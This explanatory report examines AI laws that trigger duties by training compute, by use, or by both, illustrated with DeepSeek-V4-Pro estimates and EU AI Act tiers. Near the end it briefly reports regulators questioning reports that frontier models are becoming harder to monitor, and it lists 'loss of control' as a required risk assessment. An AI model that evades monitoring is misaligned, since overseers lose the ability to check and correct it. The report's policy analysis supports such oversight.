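# Regulating AI by Training Compute and by Use: Designing and Judging Dual Triggers

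## Compute tests, use tests and rules that join them

Many artificial intelligence laws use one of two tests to decide which companies owe which duties. A compute test attaches duties to a model when the computation used to train it exceeds a stated threshold. A use test attaches duties to a system because of the sector, decision or setting in which people use it, such as hiring, lending or running a power grid. A regime that uses both tests is a dual trigger. The amount of computation is an imperfect proxy for how capable the model is, and the use is an imperfect proxy for how much harm it could do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is a sharp boundary. Two nearly identical models can therefore fall on opposite sides of it.

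DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026. Anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Suppose a software firm builds a tool on it for ranking job applicants and sells the tool to a supermarket chain.

Under a compute test, only DeepSeek can have duties, and whether it does depends on the size of its training run. Above the threshold, it might have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The supermarket chain has no duties, even if the tool rejects every applicant over fifty. Under a use test that lists hiring, the software firm and the supermarket chain have duties, such as checking the tool for bias and keeping a person in charge of the decision. DeepSeek probably has none, because it made the model for no particular purpose.

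### What training compute measures

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the computer measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This happens trillions of times. Each addition or multiplication of decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations used in training.

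That total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, the chip's performance is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of one Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that rate for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

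Nobody has to count the steps one by one. *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) gives the usual approximation, which goes back to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

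For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, N × D is 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 2 × 10^24. Six times that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That much computation would take about 63,000 A100 chips a full week at top speed, which real chips never sustain. The total is a fifth above the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and roughly an eighth of 10^26, the threshold American lawmakers have favoured. The example is realistic in size, since *Kimi K3*, the published description of a recent Chinese model, lists 104 billion active parameters.

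N should count only the active parameters, the ones that do arithmetic on a given token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a small part of the network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this part has 49 billion parameters and that the company trained the model on 33 trillion tokens. The estimate is then 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3 percent short of 10^25. Mistakenly using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26 and place the model above every threshold discussed here.

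A margin of 3 percent is smaller than the error in the method. The multiplier of 6 is a convention, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of AI training, puts the realistic range at 5 to 8. A multiplier of 5 gives 8.1 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a multiplier of 8 gives 1.3 × 10^25. DeepSeek also did further training after the main run, in which it trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then merged their skills into one model. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that such later training usually added about 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. An extra 1 percent would leave DeepSeek-V4-Pro below 10^25, and an extra 14 percent would put it above. So whether DeepSeek has any obligations under a 10^25 threshold depends on counting rules that a legislature or regulator has to write down.

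Training compute is harder for outsiders to estimate than for the developer, because many companies publish neither N nor D. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, and it inferred 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the model's benchmark scores. This is a reasonable way for a researcher to guess, but it would be circular for a regulator, since the point of counting compute is to learn something about capability before the test scores exist.

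### Why regulators count it

Larger training runs have tended to give more capable models. As developers increase parameters, data and compute together, a model's prediction error on unseen text falls along a smooth curve, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. The model's practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and that performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reported that benchmark accuracy also rises predictably with training compute.

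*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much of a model's performance compute explains. The study covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens and compares that with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With developer and release period held constant, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

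In their results, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier but only 32 percent of the variation across all 809 models. The frontier figure comes from comparing the scores of the best model in an early period and the best in a late one, between which compute had grown about 5,000-fold. It explains how the frontier moved, but is much weaker evidence about which of two models with similar compute is more capable. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. A compute threshold can therefore separate the largest models of a period from the many small ones fairly well, but it is poor at ranking models close to it. The benchmark used, MMLU-Pro, also measures capability rather than harm.

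Regulators accept this roughness largely because of timing. A developer chooses N and D before it starts a training run, so it can estimate the total in advance. A regulator can then ask for plans, security measures or, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests, an audit before the run begins. By contrast, nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists or count its users until it is released. Heim and Koessler add that the companies renting out the chips can check a developer's figure without seeing its trade secrets, and that compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the lawyer Zach Harned reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, once put the cost of a 10^25 run at $7–10 million and that of a 10^26 run at ten times as much.

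Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and they would use it only as an initial filter. A company whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time.

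### The use test, and whom it binds

Hiring shows how a use test works. The EU's AI Act lists the recruitment and selection of people among its high-risk uses because, according to the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. In one of the guidance's examples, a recruitment agency uses a tool that searches social media, job boards and the agency's own files, then returns a shortlist based on criteria that recruiters enter, such as years of experience. The Commission treats this as high-risk because the filtering directly affects who gets selected. The size of the model plays no part in the reasoning, so the test covers a tiny model that ranks CVs but not a huge one that suggests recipes. Recruitment and CV screening stayed on the list when the EU postponed the deadlines for these rules in 2026, according to the law firm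 Morgan Lewis (2026).

A use test applies later than a compute test, because there is no use to regulate until someone decides to rank applicants with a model. It also tends to bind different companies. Lawyers distinguish the provider, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work. In the hiring example, DeepSeek is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the hiring tool, and the supermarket chain is the deployer. A compute test binds DeepSeek, while a use test binds the supermarket chain and usually the software firm.

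According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, a business that builds a system internally, or substantially modifies one it bought, may count as a provider and take on the heavier duties. If the supermarket chain downloaded DeepSeek's weights and built its own ranking tool without the software firm, it could be both provider and deployer.

### Three ways to join the tests

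A legislature that wants both tests has to specify how they combine. The table shows how each way of combining them applies to the same three cases.

| Rule | Large model, no listed use | Small model that ranks job applicants | Large model that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Either-test rule**: meeting one test is enough | Duties | Duties | Duties |
| **Both-tests rule**: duties arise only when both tests are met | None | None | Duties |
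| **Tiered rule**: each test brings its own duties, and meeting both brings more | Compute duties | Use duties | Both sets, and any extra duties for the combination |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10^25, so the supermarket chain's use of it for hiring belongs in the middle column. The chain would owe duties under an either-test rule but none under a both-tests rule. Under a tiered rule, the chain would owe the hiring duties, and DeepSeek would owe none of the compute duties.

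The table does not show who must act, which is hard to settle under the both-tests rule. If the duties fall on the model's provider, DeepSeek becomes liable because of what a customer chose to do, and with downloadable weights it may never learn of the customer. If they fall on the deployer, the supermarket chain's duties depend on a compute figure it cannot check. A tiered rule avoids most of this problem because each company's duties depend on facts it knows.

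### The American beginnings

The first compute test in force was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report any "ongoing or planned" training of powerful models, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the Secretary wrote a better definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so it depended on the kind of danger the drafters had in mind. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out the following month. No model in Epoch AI's dataset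 that was released while the order stood had therefore crossed the threshold, although the duty to report planned training could apply well before a release.

California came close to writing a compute test into statute. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill paired the 10^26 line with a training cost of $100 million, and it would have required developers of models that large to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. They would also have needed the ability to shut down models under their control, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. (A narrower successor, SB 53, became law a year later.)

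Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, made the choice between compute and use tests central to the dispute. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or involved in critical decisions. It would not cover small, specialised models, which he said might be as dangerous as large ones, yet it would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. These two problems need different fixes. An either-test rule, which adds a use test as an alternative to the compute test, would cover dangerous small models, but large models doing basic work would stay covered. Requiring both tests would exempt those large models but still leave out the small ones.

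## Choosing whether one test or both must be met

Any legal trigger can miss systems that later cause harm or impose duties on systems that never would, and Newsom's two objections to SB 1047 match these two errors. A rule that applies when either test is met misses fewer harmful systems than a rule that requires both, but it also imposes duties on more harmless ones. The choice between them depends on how often each test misclassifies systems and whether both tests misclassify the same ones.

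### How closely compute tracks risk

Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk in three steps. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually brings greater abilities, and greater abilities allow worse misuse and lead people to rely on the model for more important things. Each step holds only loosely, so the connection between compute and risk is looser still. They conclude that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. They would therefore use compute only as a first filter. They would also let a company drop precautions, such as extra security for the weights, once evaluations showed its model to be harmless.

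They directly answer one critic, the computer scientist Sara Hooker. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called such thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. At the time, she led the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes the same argument to policymakers and relies largely on her evidence, so the two papers are effectively one argument.

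Part of that argument is that small models keep beating larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores from models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. But these comparisons count parameters, and training compute depends just as much on the amount of data, so a small model trained on a lot of data may have used a lot of compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to the critics from the month after Newsom's veto, accepts that smaller models sometimes win but points out that the most advanced language models had consistently been those with the most training compute.

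The data from Mertens and colleagues support both sides. Among major developers, the compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro (15 percent, adjusted for guessing) fell about 50-fold, from roughly 10^23 FLOP to a few times 10^21. Yet growth in compute alone could account for the entire rise in the best score. Together, these results suggest that new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models and later in much smaller ones. Transformer defends compute thresholds only for the first stage, to find the models most likely to have a new dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. Once small models have the same ability, a fixed compute test misses them.

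A harder problem for the compute test is that developers can improve a model's results after the main training run. They can have it reason at greater length, or produce many answers and keep the best, and none of that computation counts as training. Hooker cites the same estimate as Heim and Koessler, that enhancements after training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could set the compute threshold about ten times lower as a buffer, which would cover only part of that range. They also expected the enhancements to improve gradually, without letting a small model skip several generations.

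This objection has grown stronger since 2024 because of reasoning models, which developers train further to work through problems step by step. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that thresholds designed before these models would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it samples many answers and reasons for longer. The hundredfold gap is illustrative, not measured, but a gap near that size would defeat the buffer. Ansari still considers training compute a useful pre-screen. Transformer suggested counting the extra computation too, or covering any model that matches the abilities of those above the line, which it admitted was "a bit of a fudge".

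Cohere's best point is that a model's risk depends on how it is used. It compares judging a model by its compute to judging electricity by its wattage, when the danger depends on whether the current reaches a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar one that summarises patients' notes, even at the same compute. Heim and Koessler agree, and want rules for the application itself to deal with discrimination in hiring, education and public services. They also think most AI requirements should not depend on compute at all. Cohere's argument therefore defeats a compute test only where compute is the sole test.

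Hooker also complains that two models with equal compute get equal treatment even if only one has had safety training. The trigger does treat them equally, but the safeguards can differ if the models are evaluated after meeting the trigger and before safeguards are assigned. She also complains that no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26 operations, which is no longer true since Grok-3.

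Hooker would rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. Transformer's general objection to measuring danger directly is that it would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and that startups could least afford them. An index built from ordinary benchmarks has less of this problem because they are cheaper to run. But Heim and Koessler warn that companies can game easy benchmarks, and scores are available only once there is a model to test.

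*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal about the machine-learning conference's role, describes some researchers as supporting well-executed compute thresholds, some as wanting to avoid them, and others as wanting to use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. The evidence best fits the third position, because compute is useful for deciding which models to examine first but is a poor basis for deciding what their developers must ultimately do.

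### What a use test catches and misses

A use test catches the cases in Cohere's electricity comparison, where a model of any size does a job in which mistakes hurt people. In a rough initial ranking of possible triggers, Heim and Koessler rated training compute as a medium indicator of risk, and the application as a high indicator for some risks and a low one for others. They judged compute easier to measure and harder to evade than the application.

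The risks that a use test misses are mostly those that do not depend on a listed use. Thieves can steal a model's weights before anyone has used the model, and a customer can misuse a general assistant that the developer sold for writing emails. A use test can also apply too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that some duties are hard to impose if companies must act before they can know that the rule covers them. For example, a developer that learns only at the point of sale that its model will be used for diagnosis cannot go back and secure the training run.

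A use test can also catch too much. A list that simply includes hiring would cover a program that sorts applications alphabetically, so the error rate depends heavily on how carefully the drafters define each use.

### The error rates of combined tests

Nobody has measured how often either test is wrong, but invented figures can illustrate how the errors combine. Suppose the compute test misses 30 percent of harmful systems and wrongly catches 10 percent of harmless ones, and the use test is wrong about 20 percent of each. Suppose also that the tests err independently, so that when one test misses a harmful system, that doesn't change the chance that the other misses it too, and the same goes for wrongly catching a harmless one.

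An either-test rule misses a harmful system only if both tests miss it, which happens for 6 percent of harmful systems (0.30 × 0.20). A both-tests rule misses a harmful system if either test misses it, which happens for 44 percent (1 − 0.70 × 0.80). The both-tests rule does better on harmless systems, wrongly catching 2 percent of them (0.10 × 0.20), compared with 28 percent under the either-test rule (1 − 0.90 × 0.80). The table applies these rates to 1,000 systems, of which 100 are harmful.

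| Rule | Harmful systems missed | Harmless systems caught | Caught out of 100 harmful | Caught out of 900 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test alone | 30% | 10% | 70 | 90 |
| Use test alone | 20% | 20% | 80 | 180 |
| Either-test rule | 6% | 28% | 94 | 252 |
| Both-tests rule | 44% | 2% | 56 | 18 |

Switching from the both-tests rule to the either-test rule catches 38 more harmful systems and 234 more harmless ones, or about six harmless systems for each harmful one. The either-test rule is therefore better if missing a harmful system is more than about six times as bad as regulating a harmless one. This threshold rises as harmful systems become rarer, and would be about 68 times if only 10 of the 1,000 systems were harmful.

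The burden of the duty therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the tests. Sending a regulator a short notice takes little work, so a legislature can require it under an either-test rule and accept many needless notices. Needless applications are harder to accept when the duty is to obtain a licence that takes a year to get. Heim and Koessler similarly advise pairing crude measures with light duties.

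Independence is the shakiest assumption in this calculation. If each test's error rates stay the same but the compute test also misses every harmful system that the use test misses, the either-test rule misses 20 percent of harmful systems and the both-tests rule misses 30 percent. If the tests never miss the same harmful system, the either-test rule misses none and the both-tests rule misses 50 percent. The two rules' miss rates always add up to 50 percent, the sum of the two tests' own miss rates (30 and 20 percent), and correlation only changes how that total divides between the rules. For harmless systems, the two rules' rates of wrong catches always add up to 30 percent. The both-tests rule wrongly catches between 0 and 10 percent, and the either-test rule accounts for the rest of the total.

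The choice of rule therefore matters more when the tests miss different systems than when they miss the same ones. Compute and use tests probably do miss different systems to some extent. A small diagnostic tool falls below any compute threshold but has a listed use, while a huge model that is never deployed exceeds the threshold but has no listed use. To that extent, 44 percent underestimates what a rule requiring both tests would miss. However, both tests miss a capable general model just under the compute threshold.

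### Seven cases

Seven invented systems show where the mistakes occur. The compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The list of uses includes hiring, medical diagnosis and hospital triage (sorting patients by urgency), but not photo sorting, weather forecasting or general assistance.

| Case | Compute test | Use test | Either-test rule | Both-tests rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. General model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, used only inside its lab | Met | Not met | Caught | Missed |
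| B. General model, 6 × 10^25 FLOP, sold to millions | Not met | Not met | Missed | Missed |
| C. Tiny classifier for hospital triage | Not met | Met | Caught | Missed |
| D. Photo sorter | Not met | Not met | Left alone | Left alone |
| E. Model of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, distilled from a larger one, that screens job applicants | Not met | Met | Caught | Missed |
| F. Weather model, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Met | Not met | Caught | Left alone |
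| G. Model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP sold for diagnosis | Met | Met | Caught | Caught |

The both-tests rule covers only G. It leaves out the triage classifier, which could send a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue, and the hiring model, which could reject thousands of good applicants. It also omits model A, whose abilities may be the most dangerous on the list and whose weights somebody might steal. Companies could also avoid the rule by making sure a model doesn't meet one of the tests. G's developer could do this by halving its training compute, even if the model still did the same work in the same hospitals.

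The either-test rule catches all four of these systems, but it also catches F, the weather model. F needed a great deal of computation, but it cannot write malware or advise anyone on pathogens. Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds for general-purpose models, and doubt that they suit specialised fields where the link between scale and ability is less well established. A compute test limited to general-purpose models would not cover F.

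Case E could fall outside both tests. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives the small model much of the larger one's ability with little compute. Unless the counting rules say otherwise, the 3 × 10^24 counted for E excludes the compute used to train the larger model. E meets the use test only because of its present job, so it would meet neither test if the same developer sold it as a general assistant.

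Model B is already in that position. It was trained with 60 percent of the compute needed to cross the line and has no listed use, yet millions of people depend on it, and one fault could affect them all. A hospital that used B for triage would have duties under the use test, but B's developer would have none for the model itself. Whether the law requires one test or both, it would not cover B, which meets neither. It would need a lower compute line or a further test, such as the number of users. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing that number with compute to catch the most widely used models.

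*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes instead that frontier AI laws apply to large developers, whatever the model or its use. It leaves some role for rules based on the model or its use but gives them less weight. A developer-based trigger would cover A and B if their developers were large enough, but it would miss the hospital classifier if a small firm made it. It could therefore replace the compute test more easily than the use test.

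### Whether the tests should share duties

The either-test rule does well on these cases only if the duties it triggers are useful. If the law attached the same duties to both tests, the maker of the triage classifier would have to check whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, even though it only outputs "urgent" or "not urgent". The lab in case A would have to audit its model for bias against job applicants, even though there are no applicants.

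Some would therefore say that the tests should not be merged. A compute test is meant for large-scale harms from very capable models, and a use test for harms to individual patients, borrowers or job applicants. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises, by default, choosing a threshold that fits the regulation's purpose. Heim and Koessler likewise keep the duties separate, with evaluations and security for models above the compute threshold and other rules for applications.

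The objection also exposes a weakness in the error arithmetic, which treated "harmful" as a single category. A compute test isn't meant to catch a biased hiring tool, so missing one shouldn't count as an error. If each test has its own duties, it is fair to judge each by how often it misses the harms it was meant to catch.

This argument against common duties is convincing, and it favours the tiered rule. Under that rule, the lab in case A would owe evaluations and security, C and E would trigger duties suited to medicine and hiring, and G would trigger both sets. F's developer would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and could then drop the precautions. B would still fall outside the rule, since separating the duties does not change who meets the tests.

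It is a less convincing argument for keeping the two sets of duties entirely unconnected, because the harms overlap. Heim and Koessler themselves say that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a biased output does more damage. Hooker stresses that risk comes from the whole system, including connected tools and other models. In case G, the company selling the diagnostic product may be unable to find a fault in a model it did not train, and the model's developer may not know how doctors use the answers.

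A both-tests condition therefore makes sense only for adding a duty that neither company could carry out alone. For G, it could require the developer to give the seller any test results relevant to diagnosis, and the seller to report failures to the developer.

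## How the European Union and South Korea join the two tests

The European Union's AI Act is a tiered rule. Some of its duties depend on what a model can do, measured mainly by training compute, and others on what people use a system for. In Aspen Digital's collection of AI definitions, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues recount that the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted systems by their intended purpose alone. ChatGPT, which became popular in late 2022, had no single purpose. In later negotiations, the European Parliament wanted public disclosures for every large general model, while the Council, which represents national governments, preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission suggested heavier duties for more capable models, and the final Act has tiers of this kind.

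### Duties that follow from the model

The model rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into products. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication, and Lenhart and colleagues note that a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition however much compute its training took. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

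Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through the many products built on them. Article 51 gives this label to models with "high-impact capabilities", which a model is presumed to have if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, using criteria in Annex XIII. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows that this year's amendments did not change Articles 51 to 55.

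Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will, so the notice can be due before training ends. In the same notice, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. This is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended, except that the company has to show why its model should be exempt.

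Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The usual formula places DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3 percent below the 10^25 threshold. The Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from the documentation duties in Article 53, but not if the model has systemic risk. If DeepSeek's licence qualifies, the company must provide little more than a copyright policy and a summary of its training data while the model is below the threshold. It would have to meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55 if the model were above it.

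### Duties that follow from the use

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I and needs outside assessment, such as a medical device. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only minor tasks within those areas.

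The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of its training data, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must keep automatic logs and be appropriately accurate and secure. Before selling it, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. Providers of hiring tools do this check themselves, with no outside body involved. Article 26 gives the deployer lighter duties, mainly to use the system properly and watch for problems.

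### One hiring tool and three companies

Now suppose the software firm pays a developer for access to a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the compute threshold, and builds the supermarket chain's hiring tool on it.

| Company | Main duties | Articles | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Notify the Commission, document and evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | 52, 53, 55 | 2 August 2025 |
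| Model developer and software firm | Agree in writing what information, access and help the developer will provide | 25(4) | 2 December 2027 |
| Software firm | Manage risks, check data, keep documentation, build in logs and human oversight, assess the tool before sale | 8–17, 43 | 2 December 2027 |
| Supermarket chain | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, tell applicants about it | 26 | 2 December 2027 |

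The supermarket chain would not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. That requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

Nothing in the table depends on the tool meeting both tests. Article 25(4) applies to any general-purpose model supplied for a high-risk system, whether its training took 10^23 FLOP or 10^26, so the Act ties the exchange of information between developer and seller to use alone. This is probably better than requiring both tests, because a software firm can be just as unable to find a fault in a small model it did not train as in a large one.

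The exchange is harder to arrange when the weights are free to download. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of other open-source components from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. If the software firm had downloaded DeepSeek's weights, the two companies would still need an agreement, even though DeepSeek might not know the firm existed.

A different part of Article 25 applies if the supermarket chain does without the tool and has a general chatbot screen its applicants. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the software firm's duties as well as its own. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, uses almost this example to show how a deployer can become a provider. (A company that retrains a model heavily can also become the provider of the model itself, and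 the Commission's guidelines set that point at one third of the original compute.)

The chatbot's maker must then help the new provider. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The regulation also added fines for refusing. But the maker does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the chain would then have to meet all its duties without the maker's help.

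The two tracks also have different supervisors. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise the software firm and the supermarket chain. If the model's developer also sold the hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both. The 2026 regulation extends this arrangement to companies in the same group, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and courts. The supermarket chain would answer to its national authority whoever sold the tool.

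### The Act in December 2026

So far, only the model track is in effect. Providers of new models have had to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. Enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

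The official text of the 2026 regulation keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, which is also when enforcement against model providers begins. It moves the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed these duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before they had detailed guidance.

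The AI Office is already using its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

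Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers want the Commission to go further by running its own evaluations and, if needed, imposing fines and removing models from the market. According to Uuk, they object in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including compute figures. Until it can, a company close to 10^25 FLOP largely decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

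For the hiring tool, this means that only the model's developer has duties under the two tracks today. The software firm and the supermarket chain still have to obey data protection and discrimination law, as well as the Act's bans and some of its transparency rules. But from August 2026 to December 2027, the EU is enforcing a compute test without its matching use test. Cohere's objection that risk depends on what a model is connected to is strongest during this period, because a huge model that suggests recipes has to undergo evaluation even though a tiny program that sorts emergency patients has no high-risk duties yet.

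Some effects of the delay will outlast it. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market from when the provider first sold that type and model, so the software firm could go on selling an unchanged version to new customers in 2029. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The rule gives providers a reason to sell early and change little. It is also unclear when replacing a hiring tool's underlying language model, which may be necessary every year or so, would count as a significant change.

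The delay also affects the link between the tracks, because Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act. The software firm can already ask the developer for the general documentation that Article 53 requires for companies building on its model, but it does not yet have a right to the further help in Article 25.

One argument for starting with the model track is that it is easier. It covers a small number of large companies and has one central supervisor, whereas the use track depends on 27 national systems and covers every employer that buys a screening tool. But this order does little for the applicants whom a faulty tool rejects in the meantime.

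### Where critics see gaps and overlaps

Bias in hiring can begin in the model and appear only in use. Lenhart and colleagues point out that bias, misinformation and privacy violations can come from general-purpose models of any size. Even above 10^25 FLOP, the model developer's duties may not cover these harms, because the Act defines systemic risks as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and older, simpler systems have discriminated for decades. Lenhart and colleagues say that negotiators working on the Act's code of practice debated whether such risks count as systemic. The final code, which model providers can follow to show that they comply, requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Responsibility for a biased ranking therefore falls mainly on the software firm,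 which can test the results but cannot retrain the model.

Ansari describes similar complaints from two other critics. Kontosis argues that the Act puts duties on developers but leaves largely unresolved who is accountable when a deployed system causes harm. Carey objects to using systemic risk as the trigger for the strictest duties, because this leaves much of the definition of that risk to private companies. The Act is also weak on models that a developer uses only internally. Ansari cites work by Pistillo finding that the Act applies to AI systems used this way, with narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out what the duties require in practice.

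The use track can also impose duties on someone poorly equipped to meet them. Lenhart and colleagues take an example from Boine and Rolnick (2025), in which a schoolteacher decides to evaluate students with a language model. Assessing students is a listed use, so the teacher or the school might become the provider of a high-risk system and have to handle the risk management and paperwork. Moving those duties to the model's developer would help the teacher, but a developer cannot foresee every use. If the developer had to tune a separate model for each risky use, the models would no longer be general-purpose.

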